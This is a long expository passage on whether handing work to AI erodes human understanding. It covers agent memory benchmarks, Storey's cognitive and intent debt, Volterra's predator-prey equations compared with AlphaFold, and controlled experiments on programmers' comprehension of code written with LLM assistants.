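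*VibeMemBench* (2026) first selected records of earlier work that had helped an agent with a particular task. These records raised the success rates of four out of five other models by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. When existing memory systems had to find the useful experience themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of system and model did no better than having no memory. Group B similarly had the useful information but did not use it.

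Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) had better results in *CoReMem*. By giving a model selective notes and training it to use them, they raised its success rate on a series of tasks from 21.0 to 25.7 per cent, with 17 per cent fewer steps. Information about where to look and which commands to run helped with the next task, and leaving out the earlier agent's reasoning did not increase the number of steps. Such notes are closer to a list of locations and commands than to a theory. However, the researchers measured only the next task, and the reasons behind a program may matter more after ten years of changes. The training changed the model's weights to make it better at using notes, not to store the theory of a particular program.

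Without memory, agents can spoil a program much as the compiler's later owners did. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs in stages to meet new demands, with only the existing code to guide them. One task starts with a tool that searches Python code and later adds other languages, so an agent that ties the whole design to Python has to rewrite it. In 77 per cent of runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Programs in public repositories deteriorated less often. On a later leaderboard from Snorkel AI, newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still passed every test at only about 14 to 16 per cent of stages. Good notes might have prevented some of this, but the benchmark does not test that. Agents now keep notes, but nobody has shown that they retain a theory of the program, so Goedecke's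 point mostly still holds.

### Three kinds of debt

Since people can write down some of a theory, it helps to know which part a team is missing, and Margaret-Anne Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) offers a way to tell. She taught a course in which student teams built software products quickly. By week eight, one team's simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. They had not written down their reasons either.

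Technical debt is the problem of code that is hard to change. Suppose a public holiday falls on a Monday, so the library's staff don't empty the returns box until Tuesday. A book returned on time on Friday evening now counts as four days late and costs the reader 80 cents. A programmer who doesn't know why the free days exist might add an exception for that date, and another for the next holiday. Each exception works, but they pile up. Someone who knew the reason would have made the program check when staff next emptied the box.

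Cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to do their work on it. The library's programmers have cognitive debt if none of them can predict how the new returns box will affect the fines. Storey applies the term to teams, so nobody has to understand everything as long as the members together understand enough to change the system safely.

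Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. The library has this debt if no comment or document explains the free days. If one programmer still remembers the reason, the team can manage until that person leaves. Alternatively, there may be a clear explanation that nobody has understood. Group B was closer to this second case because it had plenty of documents from group A. Its main problem was cognitive debt, and its patches would have added technical debt.

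Storey expects AI agents to reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, but to increase cognitive debt by writing code faster than people can understand it. She warns against using AI to produce documentation that makes a team appear to understand a system when it does not. Instead, she suggests that programmers explain to each other code they did not write, and that they have an agent rebuild a feature in a different way, a less laborious version of Naur's advice to start again. Her evidence is mostly one team's experience and other people's research. She acknowledges that some practitioners think a team can often do without this understanding, much as managers do when they trust their staff.

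An agent could probably replace the library's pile of exceptions in minutes. It could also add a comment saying that the first three days are free, though the code already shows that. It might guess why they are free, but if nobody on the team remembers, someone will have to ask the librarians.

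## Scientific models: Volterra's fish and AlphaFold's proteins

Scientists often build a model because they want to know why something happens. If a machine builds it for them, they may get a model that works without the explanation they wanted. This is more likely with some kinds of model than others, as we can see by comparing a pair of 1920s equations about fish with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

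The equations began as an attempt to explain fish-market statistics that Umberto D'Ancona, an Italian zoologist, had collected from Trieste, Fiume and Venice for 1905 to 1923. When the First World War reduced fishing, sharks and similar predators made up a larger share of the catch, in some instances 36 per cent instead of 12, according to a Harvard teaching handout. Fishing kills predators and prey alike, so it isn't obvious why less of it should favour the predators. D'Ancona asked his father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, to explain the change. In *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, Volterra (1928) describes his method as putting the process roughly into words and then translating the words into mathematics.

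### Why less fishing favoured the sharks

Volterra had no experience of fisheries, as Knuuttila and Loettgers (2016), in *Modelling as Indirect Representation?*, recount, and he started from the simplest cases. Prey on their own multiply at a steady rate, and predators on their own die out. He then had to decide how each species affects the other. He borrowed an idea from the physics of gases, where the number of collisions between two kinds of particle is proportional to the product of their densities. If there are twice as many prey and three times as many predators, they meet six times as often. In modern notation, the result is:

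```
dx/dt = ax − bxy
dy/dt = −cy + dxy
```

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these numbers change. Prey multiply at rate a when there are no predators, and predators die off at rate c when there are no prey. b measures how much encounters between the two reduce the number of prey, and d measures how much they increase the number of predators.

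Suppose that x and y are the numbers of prey and predators in thousands, that time is measured in years, and that a = 1, b = 0.01, c = 0.5 and d = 0.001, values invented to keep the algebra simple. The first equation can be written as dx/dt = x(a − by), so the number of prey is steady when y = a/b = 100. The second can be written as dy/dt = y(dx − c), so the number of predators is steady when x = c/d = 500. Both populations therefore stay constant when there are 500,000 prey and 100,000 predators.

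The growth rate of the prey therefore sets the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators sets the number of prey. The prey hold steady only if predators eat exactly as many as the prey add, so faster-breeding prey support more predators. The predators hold steady only if they eat enough to replace those that die, so predators that die faster need more prey around them.

If boats catch both species at the same rate, f, the prey multiply more slowly, at a − f, and the predators die faster, at c + f. The new balance is x = (c + f)/d and y = (a − f)/b.

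| Fishing rate f | Prey (thousands) | Predators (thousands) | Predators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (peacetime) | 800 | 70 | 8.0% |
| 0.1 (wartime) | 600 | 90 | 13.0% |
| 0 (no fishing) | 500 | 100 | 16.7% |

Fishing slows the prey's growth, which leaves less for predators to eat, so there are fewer predators. It also shortens the predators' lives, so each needs to find food faster, and keeping the populations in balance takes more prey. Less fishing reverses both effects. Since the boats take the same fraction of each species, the proportions of predators and prey in the market match those in the sea.

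Real populations rarely sit at the balance point. In Volterra's equations, the populations circle it, with many prey followed by many predators, then few prey, then few predators. Volterra showed that their averages over a full cycle equal the balance values. Dividing the first equation by x gives a − by, the prey's growth rate relative to their number. After a full cycle the prey are back where they started, so this rate must average zero, which means y must average a/b. The same reasoning gives x an average of c/d.

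A war may end before the populations complete a cycle, so the yearly changes matter. Suppose the sea is at its peacetime balance when f drops from 0.3 to 0.1. At first both species grow at 20 per cent a year and the predators' share hardly changes. The extra prey then feed more predators, which begin to eat the prey faster than the prey can breed. After four years there are roughly 400,000 prey and 110,000 predators, and the predators' share has risen from 8 to about 21 per cent. If fishing stayed low, that share would later fall as the predators starved.

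### What Volterra got from building it

Others had anticipated Volterra's main result. D'Ancona already suspected that fishing had been keeping predator numbers down. In 1884 the British zoologist Ray Lankester proposed that people who remove edible fish should destroy the fish's enemies in the same proportion. Volterra himself found the idea in Charles Darwin's writing. Darwin thought that if people in England stopped both shooting game and destroying vermin, there would probably be less game.

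By building the model, Volterra gained an explanation whose parts he could examine. He saw, for example, that fishing helps the prey only while a − f is positive. With the numbers above, fishing at a rate higher than 1 would wipe out the prey even if predators ate none.

Before writing any equations, Volterra had separated outside causes of fluctuation, such as the seasons, from causes within the two species. He wondered whether the internal causes could produce fluctuations by themselves, which D'Ancona had not asked, and he learned from the equations that they could. When he extended the model to many species, he found that a steady state was possible only if the number of species was even. According to Knuuttila and Loettgers, this disturbed him, and he came to think that such frictionless systems were ideals that nature could at best approximate. He spent the rest of his life working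 on more elaborate versions of the model.

### A forecast without a reason

Someone could instead have fitted a formula to the market records to predict the predators' share from the amount of fishing. The formula would have captured the link between less fishing and more sharks. If another war had kept the boats in port, it could have forecast the shift at least as well as Volterra's equations.

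But the formula would fit the records equally well if something else had caused the change. The Harvard University handout mentions that fishermen used to throw back inedible fish such as sharks. If hungry customers became less choosy during the war, fishermen might have kept more of the sharks they caught, and the share of sharks in the markets would have risen with no change in the sea. Someone with only the formula would have no reason to ask which had happened.

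Volterra's equations do not settle that question either. Their agreement with the records is fairly weak evidence, since the rival explanation predicts the same rise, and some philosophers think the model shows how the shift could have happened rather than how it did. But the equations also give a broader prediction. Nothing in them is specific to fishing, so if the explanation is right, anything that kills predators and prey in proportion to their numbers should help the prey.

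Atractor's *Another application* describes the same effect in California's orchards. In the late nineteenth century, farmers controlled the scale insects that were ruining their orchards by importing ladybirds to eat them. In the 1940s they turned to the insecticide DDT, which killed both, and the scale insects increased. Someone who understood why fishing favours prey could have expected this, but a formula fitted to fish markets would not have helped them. This is still an explanation after the event, and other causes may have contributed. Weisberg and Reisman, in *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008), compared several models of predators and prey to check whether the effect came from a simplifying assumption, and found that it does not depend on every detail of Volterra's model.

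### When a machine builds and a person manipulates

In *Models as Mediators* (1999), the philosopher Margaret Morrison and the historian of economics Mary Morgan argued that scientists learn from a model by building and manipulating it, and learn little by looking at it. *A manual of model behaviour*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, summarises their account under the headings of construction, functioning, representing and learning. They held that a model is partly independent of both theory and the world, so scientists can use it as an instrument to investigate either. Knuuttila (2010) similarly treats models as tools whose design makes certain questions easier to study.

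If a machine had given D'Ancona the two equations, he could still have manipulated them. Everything in the table above follows from changing a and c, and students who meet the equations in a lecture can work it out. They can explain why less fishing favours predators and answer the question about DDT. People can therefore gain a lot of understanding from a model that somebody else built, which is good evidence for the relief view.

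People who receive a model are more likely to miss the decisions that went into it. The term xy, for instance, implies that a predator surrounded by twice as many prey eats twice as many, however full it already is. Volterra had to choose that term, but someone who is given the equations may never think about it. In the late 1950s the entomologist Crawford Holling tested the idea by having a blindfolded assistant tap a table for one minute to find sandpaper discs. She found more discs when he put more on the table, but each increase was smaller than the last. Ginoux (2018) tells this story in *The Paradox of Vito Volterra's Predator-Prey Model* and also defends Volterra, who knew what he had left out and later worked on some of it, including seasons and delays.

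Even complete equations leave out some of what their makers know, though a machine could list its assumptions and a careful reader could question each of them. The American statistician Alfred Lotka had published the same pair of equations in 1925, having derived them from a general equation modelled on chemistry. Volterra acknowledged that Lotka had published first but pointed out that he himself had formulated principles about sea fisheries. The two men could do different things with the same equations, much as Naur would have predicted for two teams with the same code.

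So a person can still manipulate a model well when the machine produces two lines of algebra, because they can change any term and follow the consequences. This is much harder with a neural network that has millions of learned numbers, where a person can usually change only the inputs and observe the outputs.

### What AlphaFold predicts and what it leaves open

A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds, and its shape largely determines what the protein can do. Measuring the shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

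AlphaFold's designers trained it on well over 100,000 protein shapes that biologists had already measured. When someone enters a new protein, the program also looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain have tended to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change to one could spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The program then gives a position for each atom and a confidence score for each part of the chain. In a 2020 contest whose organisers kept newly measured shapes secret, the second version of AlphaFold often came close to the accuracy of experiments. Its public database now contains more than 200 million predictions, and two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

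AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the protein folds into it. A chain has too many possible shapes to try them all, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane (2022) checked whether the intermediate steps of AlphaFold and other predictors resembled the way real proteins fold. They found some resemblance, but the programs predicted folding pathways less accurately than a simple rule based on features such as the length of the chain.

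The same gap appears when AlphaFold is used to predict what happens if a protein is altered. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters (2022) tested it on proteins with a single altered amino acid that experiments had shown to disrupt the structure. AlphaFold predicted much the same shape as for the unaltered proteins. This makes sense if it relies on resemblance to known proteins, because one altered amino acid barely changes the resemblance. A biochemist who understood what held the protein together could have expected it to lose its structure.

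AlphaFold may still have learned some physics. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) found that it could distinguish good candidate shapes from bad ones without any information about related proteins, which suggests that it has learned something like the energy of a folded chain. Newer programs also do better on questions about stability. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, predicts what share of its time a protein spends in different shapes, including unfolded ones. But if a network has learned physics, biologists still have to work out what that physics is before they can use it to explain anything.

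However, AlphaFold has helped them understand other things, such as fertilisation. Biologists knew that sperm need certain proteins on their surface, including Izumo1 and Spaca6, but not how these worked together. Victoria Deneke, Andrea Pauli and colleagues (2024) searched for partner proteins using a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together. It predicted that a third protein, Tmem81, joins the other two. The researchers then found that male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile, and that in zebrafish the three proteins together form the site where an egg protein attaches. This explains why a sperm can fail to fertilise an egg when one of the three is missing.

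The biologists accepted the predicted fit much as they would accept someone's testimony. They didn't know why AlphaFold put those three proteins together, and for their purposes they didn't need to. They designed the experiments, and afterwards they could explain fertilisation better. So a prediction can help someone answer one question even if it leaves another unanswered, such as why a chain folds as it does.

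### Understanding through an opaque model

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is limited mainly by a lack of independent evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, rather than by the model's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

One of her examples is a network that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Doctors have long had evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles are dangerous, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Another network, also opaque, predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its predictions were fairly accurate, but little independent evidence connects the shape of a face to orientation, and the predictions may have depended on grooming or the style of the photographs.

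AlphaFold does well by this standard when biologists use it as Deneke and colleagues did. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction, and the infertile mice were evidence independent of the program's calculations. Sullivan's argument thus supports part of the relief view, but only if somebody does the work of gathering such evidence.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that her claim holds only for a weak sort of understanding. They argue that if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, then not understanding the network limits what scientists can understand with it. The fish formula supports their view, because its user couldn't learn how fishing affects sharks from any amount of evidence that it does. The fertilisation study suggests that the limit applies to whatever only the network has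 worked out. The researchers still can't explain the shapes AlphaFold worked out, but they worked out the role of those shapes in fertilisation for themselves.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in Nature in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. When a tool predicts something well, scientists may believe they understand it more deeply than they do. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test. And they may believe that the tool has no standpoint, although it reflects its data and its makers.

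A biologist who can get the shape of any protein in minutes might have the first illusion and feel that protein folding is solved. The second could arise in a laboratory that chose its questions to suit AlphaFold. Many proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape, and the laboratory might neglect these because AlphaFold is less informative about them. Messeri and Crockett drew mainly on psychology and on studies of how science works, and they did not measure how often scientists using AI have these illusions. But the first illusion fits what happened to the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base and did not notice that they had learned less.

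### Can discovery and understanding come apart?

By 2026 scientists were using AI systems that do much more of the research than AlphaFold. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) notes that people chose AlphaFold's problem and designed its training, and regards it as an advanced instrument. He is concerned with systems that form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. He compares their arrival to the move from workshops to factories, when craftsmen who knew the whole trade gave way to operators who watched machines.

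Jeannot thinks this threatens understanding in two ways. First, the theories might become too opaque for people to follow, like a chess engine's best moves, which even grandmasters cannot always explain. The second threat is to training, because doctoral students learn which questions are worth asking and when to trust a result by doing research alongside someone who already knows. If a machine can do in hours what takes a student three years, universities have a reason to hire fewer students, and in time there may be too few experts to correct the machines.

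Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They think that discovery and understanding, which used to be a single human practice, can be separated. Machines would search the enormous range of possible theories, and people would decide which questions matter, put the discoveries into terms that scientists can grasp, and work out what they mean. Some of these scientists helped to build Denario, a system of cooperating AI agents. In one demonstration, Denario identified hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of instabilities that physicists call ghosts.

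That example gives the relief view some support, because physicists can write down a symmetry and reason with it. In that respect it is more like Volterra's equations than like AlphaFold's weights, though other machine discoveries may not be. Jimenez and colleagues also worry that scientists who hand hard problems to machines will lose the patience and tolerance of ambiguity that original ideas require. They share much of Jeannot's concern about training, and both essays call for changes to scientific institutions.

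The disagreement is about whether people can still interpret results if they stop doing the search themselves. Volterra's work suggests that separating the two is sometimes difficult, since he learned about his model's limits and cycles while working out its consequences. It was apparently easier in the fertilisation study, although those biologists already had plenty of research experience. Neither essay has measurements showing which case is typical, and how much of science people should keep doing themselves is a further question.

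*The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (Ernst, Awon and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about the software that scientists already rely on. The researchers interviewed 11 people who work on long-lived programs in fields such as climate science and particle physics. They also classified 28,680 comments in which programmers admitted to shortcuts or doubts in their code. Some concerned the science itself, such as an unchecked assumption or a formula that was hard to turn into code.

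In these projects, no single builder holds the whole theory of the program. Scientists know the phenomena and the equations, programmers know the code and the machines, and they work out a shared theory by discussing and reviewing the code. One person found it quicker to write formulas in Python for colleagues to review than to write them out for someone else to program. Another described scientists and software engineers who thought they were talking about the same thing but had never checked. When experts left, the team lost part of the theory. A physicist said that the team had "lost our main font of knowledge about how we reconstructed electrons", and the same interview included the comment that documentation alone would not save them.

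Scientists who write their own software can still make mistakes. Ernst and colleagues recall that researchers retracted five prominent papers on the shapes of proteins in 2006 after discovering that a homemade program had swapped two columns of data, producing mirror images of the structures. The error had gone unnoticed for years. AI agents might well catch such mistakes sooner.

Ernst and colleagues hypothesise that agents could also start a spiral in which they write more code, scientists understand less of it, and so depend on agents even more. They held their interviews between October 2023 and June 2024, before coding tools based on language models were common in scientific computing, and did not ask about them directly. But the interviews do suggest looking at what happens when a scientist has an agent turn equations into code. The scientist no longer has to explain the equations to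 a colleague, who might have asked why a term was there.

D'Ancona, who knew the fish, and Volterra, who knew the mathematics, had conversations of that kind and later wrote about the subject together. An AI system could now give a zoologist the equations in seconds, with a clear explanation of each term. The zoologist could learn a great deal by changing the numbers, but would have to think to ask why a predator in the model never gets full.

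## Experiments on programmers who let a model write the code

Programming is easier to experiment on than science, because people can write a small program in minutes. Researchers can give everyone the same task, let only some use a language model, and then take the model away and test what they understand. Several teams have done this, and people who used a model usually understood less afterwards. Two of the studies found no clear difference, and in most of the studies, how much people understood seemed to depend heavily on how they used the model.

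Some of the experiments tested whether people had learned a new skill, and others tested whether they understood the code they had just produced. An experienced programmer may understand every line of an agent's script and learn nothing new from it, so a result about understanding does not automatically apply to learning, or vice versa.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on one job while it waits for another. Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions with examples and could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant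 running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI help.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations, several times the effects researchers found for pocket calculators, and would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01).

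In return, participants with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. The gain was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. All of them finished, however, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

The groups differed most on questions about finding and explaining faults, and least on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, and the typical participant with AI only one. Here is a mistake that a newcomer to Trio could easily make:

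```
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

The function should wait 2.1 seconds and then print a greeting, but its second line needs `await` before `trio.sleep`. Without it, Python never carries out the pause, so the greeting appears at once, along with a warning that something was never awaited. Anyone who has puzzled over that warning knows what `await` is for, while someone who pastes in a correct version may not know what happens without it. This difference is a plausible explanation of the quiz results, but the researchers did not test it by varying how many errors people encountered.

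They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
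| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as people without AI, so merely having an assistant did not seem to prevent learning. The two people who scored best let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. The relief view predicts this, but two people are very weak evidence. Participants also chose how they worked, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able.

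Some participants pasted in the assistant's code and others retyped it by hand. Those who retyped it took longer, but their quiz scores were not noticeably different, which counts against the idea that writing code teaches people because they type it.

Programmers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, including among those who had been programming for seven years or more. The history of calculators suggests that delegation is safer for people who have already learned the work, but these programmers, though they knew Python, had not learned the Trio library.

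### Planted errors in three kinds of code

Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered the library rather than each participant's own program. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people understood code they had written or prompted for earlier in the same session. Their 35 participants included students, university staff and professional developers. In this crossover experiment, each person worked under every condition, so the researchers could compare each person's results across conditions as well as compare people with each other.

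The study used three small Java tasks, each requiring a single method, or named block of code. One method removed the last line break from a piece of text, another turned percentages into grades, and the third calculated invoices for different kinds of customer. Each participant wrote one method alone, produced another with a chat assistant, and for the third only read the description. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and concealed the study's purpose so that nobody would study their code harder than usual. Participants had to correct any method that failed the researchers' tests.

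An experimenter then planted four errors in each participant's two methods, and five in a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had only read about. The errors included adding one to a number, swapping a plus for a minus and reversing a condition. Participants could consult the task description, but they had to find the errors by reading the code, without using AI or running it.

| | Code they wrote | Code they prompted for | Code they had never seen |
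|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last row adjust for differences such as coding proficiency and task order. People understood code they had prompted a model to write less well than code they wrote themselves, but far better than code they had never seen. The difference from unseen code is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), while the difference from their own code is less certain (p = 0.043).

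Writing the code was an advantage partly because participants remembered it. Participants said they had found 59.3 per cent of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3 per cent in the prompted code. A person who remembers typing a minus sign can spot a plus in its place without knowing why the sign matters. Such memory fades, so the gap between written and prompted code might be smaller after six months. But five participants also said they knew where to look because they had made mistakes while programming, which fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation of why errors are instructive.

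Unlike the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base, many of these participants noticed the difference. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 12 rated it higher for the code they had written, three rated it higher for the prompted code, and 18 rated the two equally. Participants who gave higher ratings also tended to find errors faster. Their explanations were less reliable than their ratings. One participant found the unseen code easier to follow than the prompted code and thought this was because a human had written it, although a model had written both.

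### Ten minutes saved, thirty seconds lost

Prompting cut the average time it took to produce a working method from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, a saving of 10 minutes 10 seconds. The later search took 30 seconds longer, so participants would have to search the same method about 20 times to cancel out the saving. Even if they forgot the prompted code completely and searched it as slowly as unseen code, while remembering their own perfectly, each search would take only about two minutes longer, and it would take about five searches to cancel out the saving.

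They also missed more errors, though. With four errors in each method, the average participant overlooked 0.8 of them in prompted code and 0.46 in their own, or roughly one more for every three methods. If each extra error took more than about 28 minutes to track down later, that would cancel out the time saved. Few real methods contain four errors, so this calculation probably overstates the time lost. Still, comparing only the minutes people spent writing and searching leaves out the time spent later on overlooked errors, which could be the larger part of the total.

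For one small method, the figures still support the relief view. A participant who used the assistant lost a little understanding and gained almost ten minutes, several times as long as the whole search took. They could have spent a few of those minutes studying the code. Few seem to have done so, since the screen recordings showed no obvious difference between how people checked their own code and prompted code. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the prompted code only superficially, and one of them called this "a problem for my future self."

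The results could differ for a large system. Programmers return to its code for years, often to code that someone else produced, so not understanding it causes problems many more times than in the experiment. The planted errors were also all visible within one method, whereas nobody could have seen what was wrong with group B's patches to Naur's compiler by reading a single method closely.

But an assistant also saves more time on a large system, so the saving might still outweigh the loss. Oertel and colleagues did not measure how either grows with the size of the system. Three participants saw little or no difference in their understanding on tasks this small but expected one on larger tasks. The study is therefore evidence of cognitive debt, in Storey's sense, in individuals, but the gap in their understanding was small and they closed it within the session.

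### Working in a larger program

Two studies have used larger programs, and neither found a clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar sports website with 3,818 lines of code. The students added one feature without AI and then a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into their code editor. With Copilot they finished the first part of the feature in about half the time, and their work passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. But their scores on questions about the code went from 52 to 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

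Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the website better. That should have raised their scores, so the lack of difference may hide a loss. With 15 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The study shows more clearly that finished work is no longer good evidence of understanding. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

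In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 students the code for a web shop, which had 247 files. The students had to add user registration, which meant changing at least five files. About half the students could use ChatGPT. They all then sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with ChatGPT averaged 0.59 and those without it averaged 0.62. All the students then had to add a login feature with no outside help. Only three managed it, one who had used ChatGPT for the first task and two who had not.

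The researchers found no major difference between the groups, then sorted the students by how much they relied on AI. Eight "AI-steered" students, who depended on AI to understand the system or plan their changes, averaged 0.36 for comprehension. Ten who insisted on understanding a change before making it averaged 0.76, and three who could do the whole task alone averaged 0.73. Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT finished the registration task, but none of the eight completed the login feature.

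These contrasts are weak evidence of what AI does to people. The researchers used the comprehension results to help decide which category a student belonged to, so the categories were bound to differ in comprehension. Three of the eight AI-steered students also had no AI during the experiment, so using it that day cannot explain their low scores. Relying on AI in the past may have weakened their skills, or weaker programmers may rely on AI more, and the study cannot show which explanation is right.

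### Agents that edit the code themselves

Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment had to move the assistant's answers into their own code, a step that a coding agent removes. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues compared an agent with a deliberately unhelpful chatbot. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a variant of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn on a 25-square board. One group had an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each change. The other group had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to do most of the writing themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

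Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it, and scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot group. Half the questions tested whether they recognised what their code contained, which is largely a matter of memory. The others were about what a piece of code was for, or how the website would behave if the code changed. The agent group did worse on both recognition and purpose.

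The exception was the questions about changes, on which the researchers found no clear loss. These were the only what-if questions, and each student answered at most three, too few to rule out a difference.

The students also had to extend their games, with only the restricted chatbot to help, by adding another way to win, colouring the symbols and providing a reset button. The agent group did about as well as the chatbot group, but its members started from better code, which in the short run made up for what they did not understand. When the researchers compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse, as Naur would have expected.

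Reviewing the agent's work closely seemed to help. Students who accepted changes one file at a time scored 0.78 on the questions, compared with 0.62 for those who let changes through automatically, but even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. This is some of the most direct support for the loss view's claim that people learn less from checking than from making, but it rests on seven careful reviewers, and none of the participants expected questions.

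A further experiment suggests that using AI most weakens programmers' ability to answer open questions about their code. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarises a study of 69 people who did one programming task with AI and one without. The typical participant completed 84 per cent of the task with AI and 35 per cent without it, but then answered 87.5 per cent of questions about the code correctly, compared with 100 per cent without AI. The loss was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why they had written something in a particular way. Such questions test part of what Naur meant by a theory. The newsletter is a second-hand account, and participants had usually written much less code to explain when they worked without AI.

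Two smaller studies found a similar split between results and understanding. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 people with little experience of C programming performed better with ChatGPT but retained less. In *ChatGPT* (2026), ten developers changed unfamiliar code, five of them with the chatbot's help. Two who used it succeeded with only a moderate understanding of the code, while all three who had a moderate understanding and worked without AI failed.

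### Small samples, short tasks and old models

These experiments involved between 10 and 69 people, mostly students. The tasks took minutes or a few hours, and the researchers usually tested people straight afterwards. No participant maintained a system for a year or was held responsible when it broke. Shen and Tamkin's participants received a flat fee and had no other reason to learn Trio, whereas a programmer who needed the library for work might have tried harder.

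The models are old by the standards of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, as did Alakmeh and colleagues. Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a small open model, and switched off its reasoning mode to get faster replies. In ten trials, it never solved the grade calculator task on the first attempt from the description alone. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, to help with the software for the experiment and its analysis.

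Nobody appears to have repeated these comparisons with a model as strong as those programmers now use. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten experienced developers working with Copilot as an agent, but it had no group without AI. Four of the ten did well on both the tests and understanding, on average passing 104.5 of 136 tests and scoring 10.8 out of 14 for understanding. Experienced people can evidently direct an agent and still understand the result, at least over a couple of hours.

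A better model could widen the gap or narrow it. If people learn from errors, users of a model that makes fewer errors have less to learn from. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did, because some of their participants had to think hard about what to ask the assistant, and an agent requires less of this. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might write code that is closer to what a programmer expects and so easier to understand. In the zic-zac-zoe study, students whose agents had written shorter programs understood them better. A strong model could also explain its code more accurately, but this would only help people who ask for an explanation.

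### Does it matter more how people use the tool?

In several of these studies, people who used AI and stayed involved in the work understood it best. Among Qiao and colleagues' students, the half with the higher comprehension scores switched from writing or inserting code back to looking at code an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other half. The lower-scoring half spent about three times as large a share of their session reading Copilot's replies. Oertel and colleagues found that people who pasted more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the model's code were slower to find errors. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the developers who understood most ran more tests themselves and asked the agent for fewer checks.

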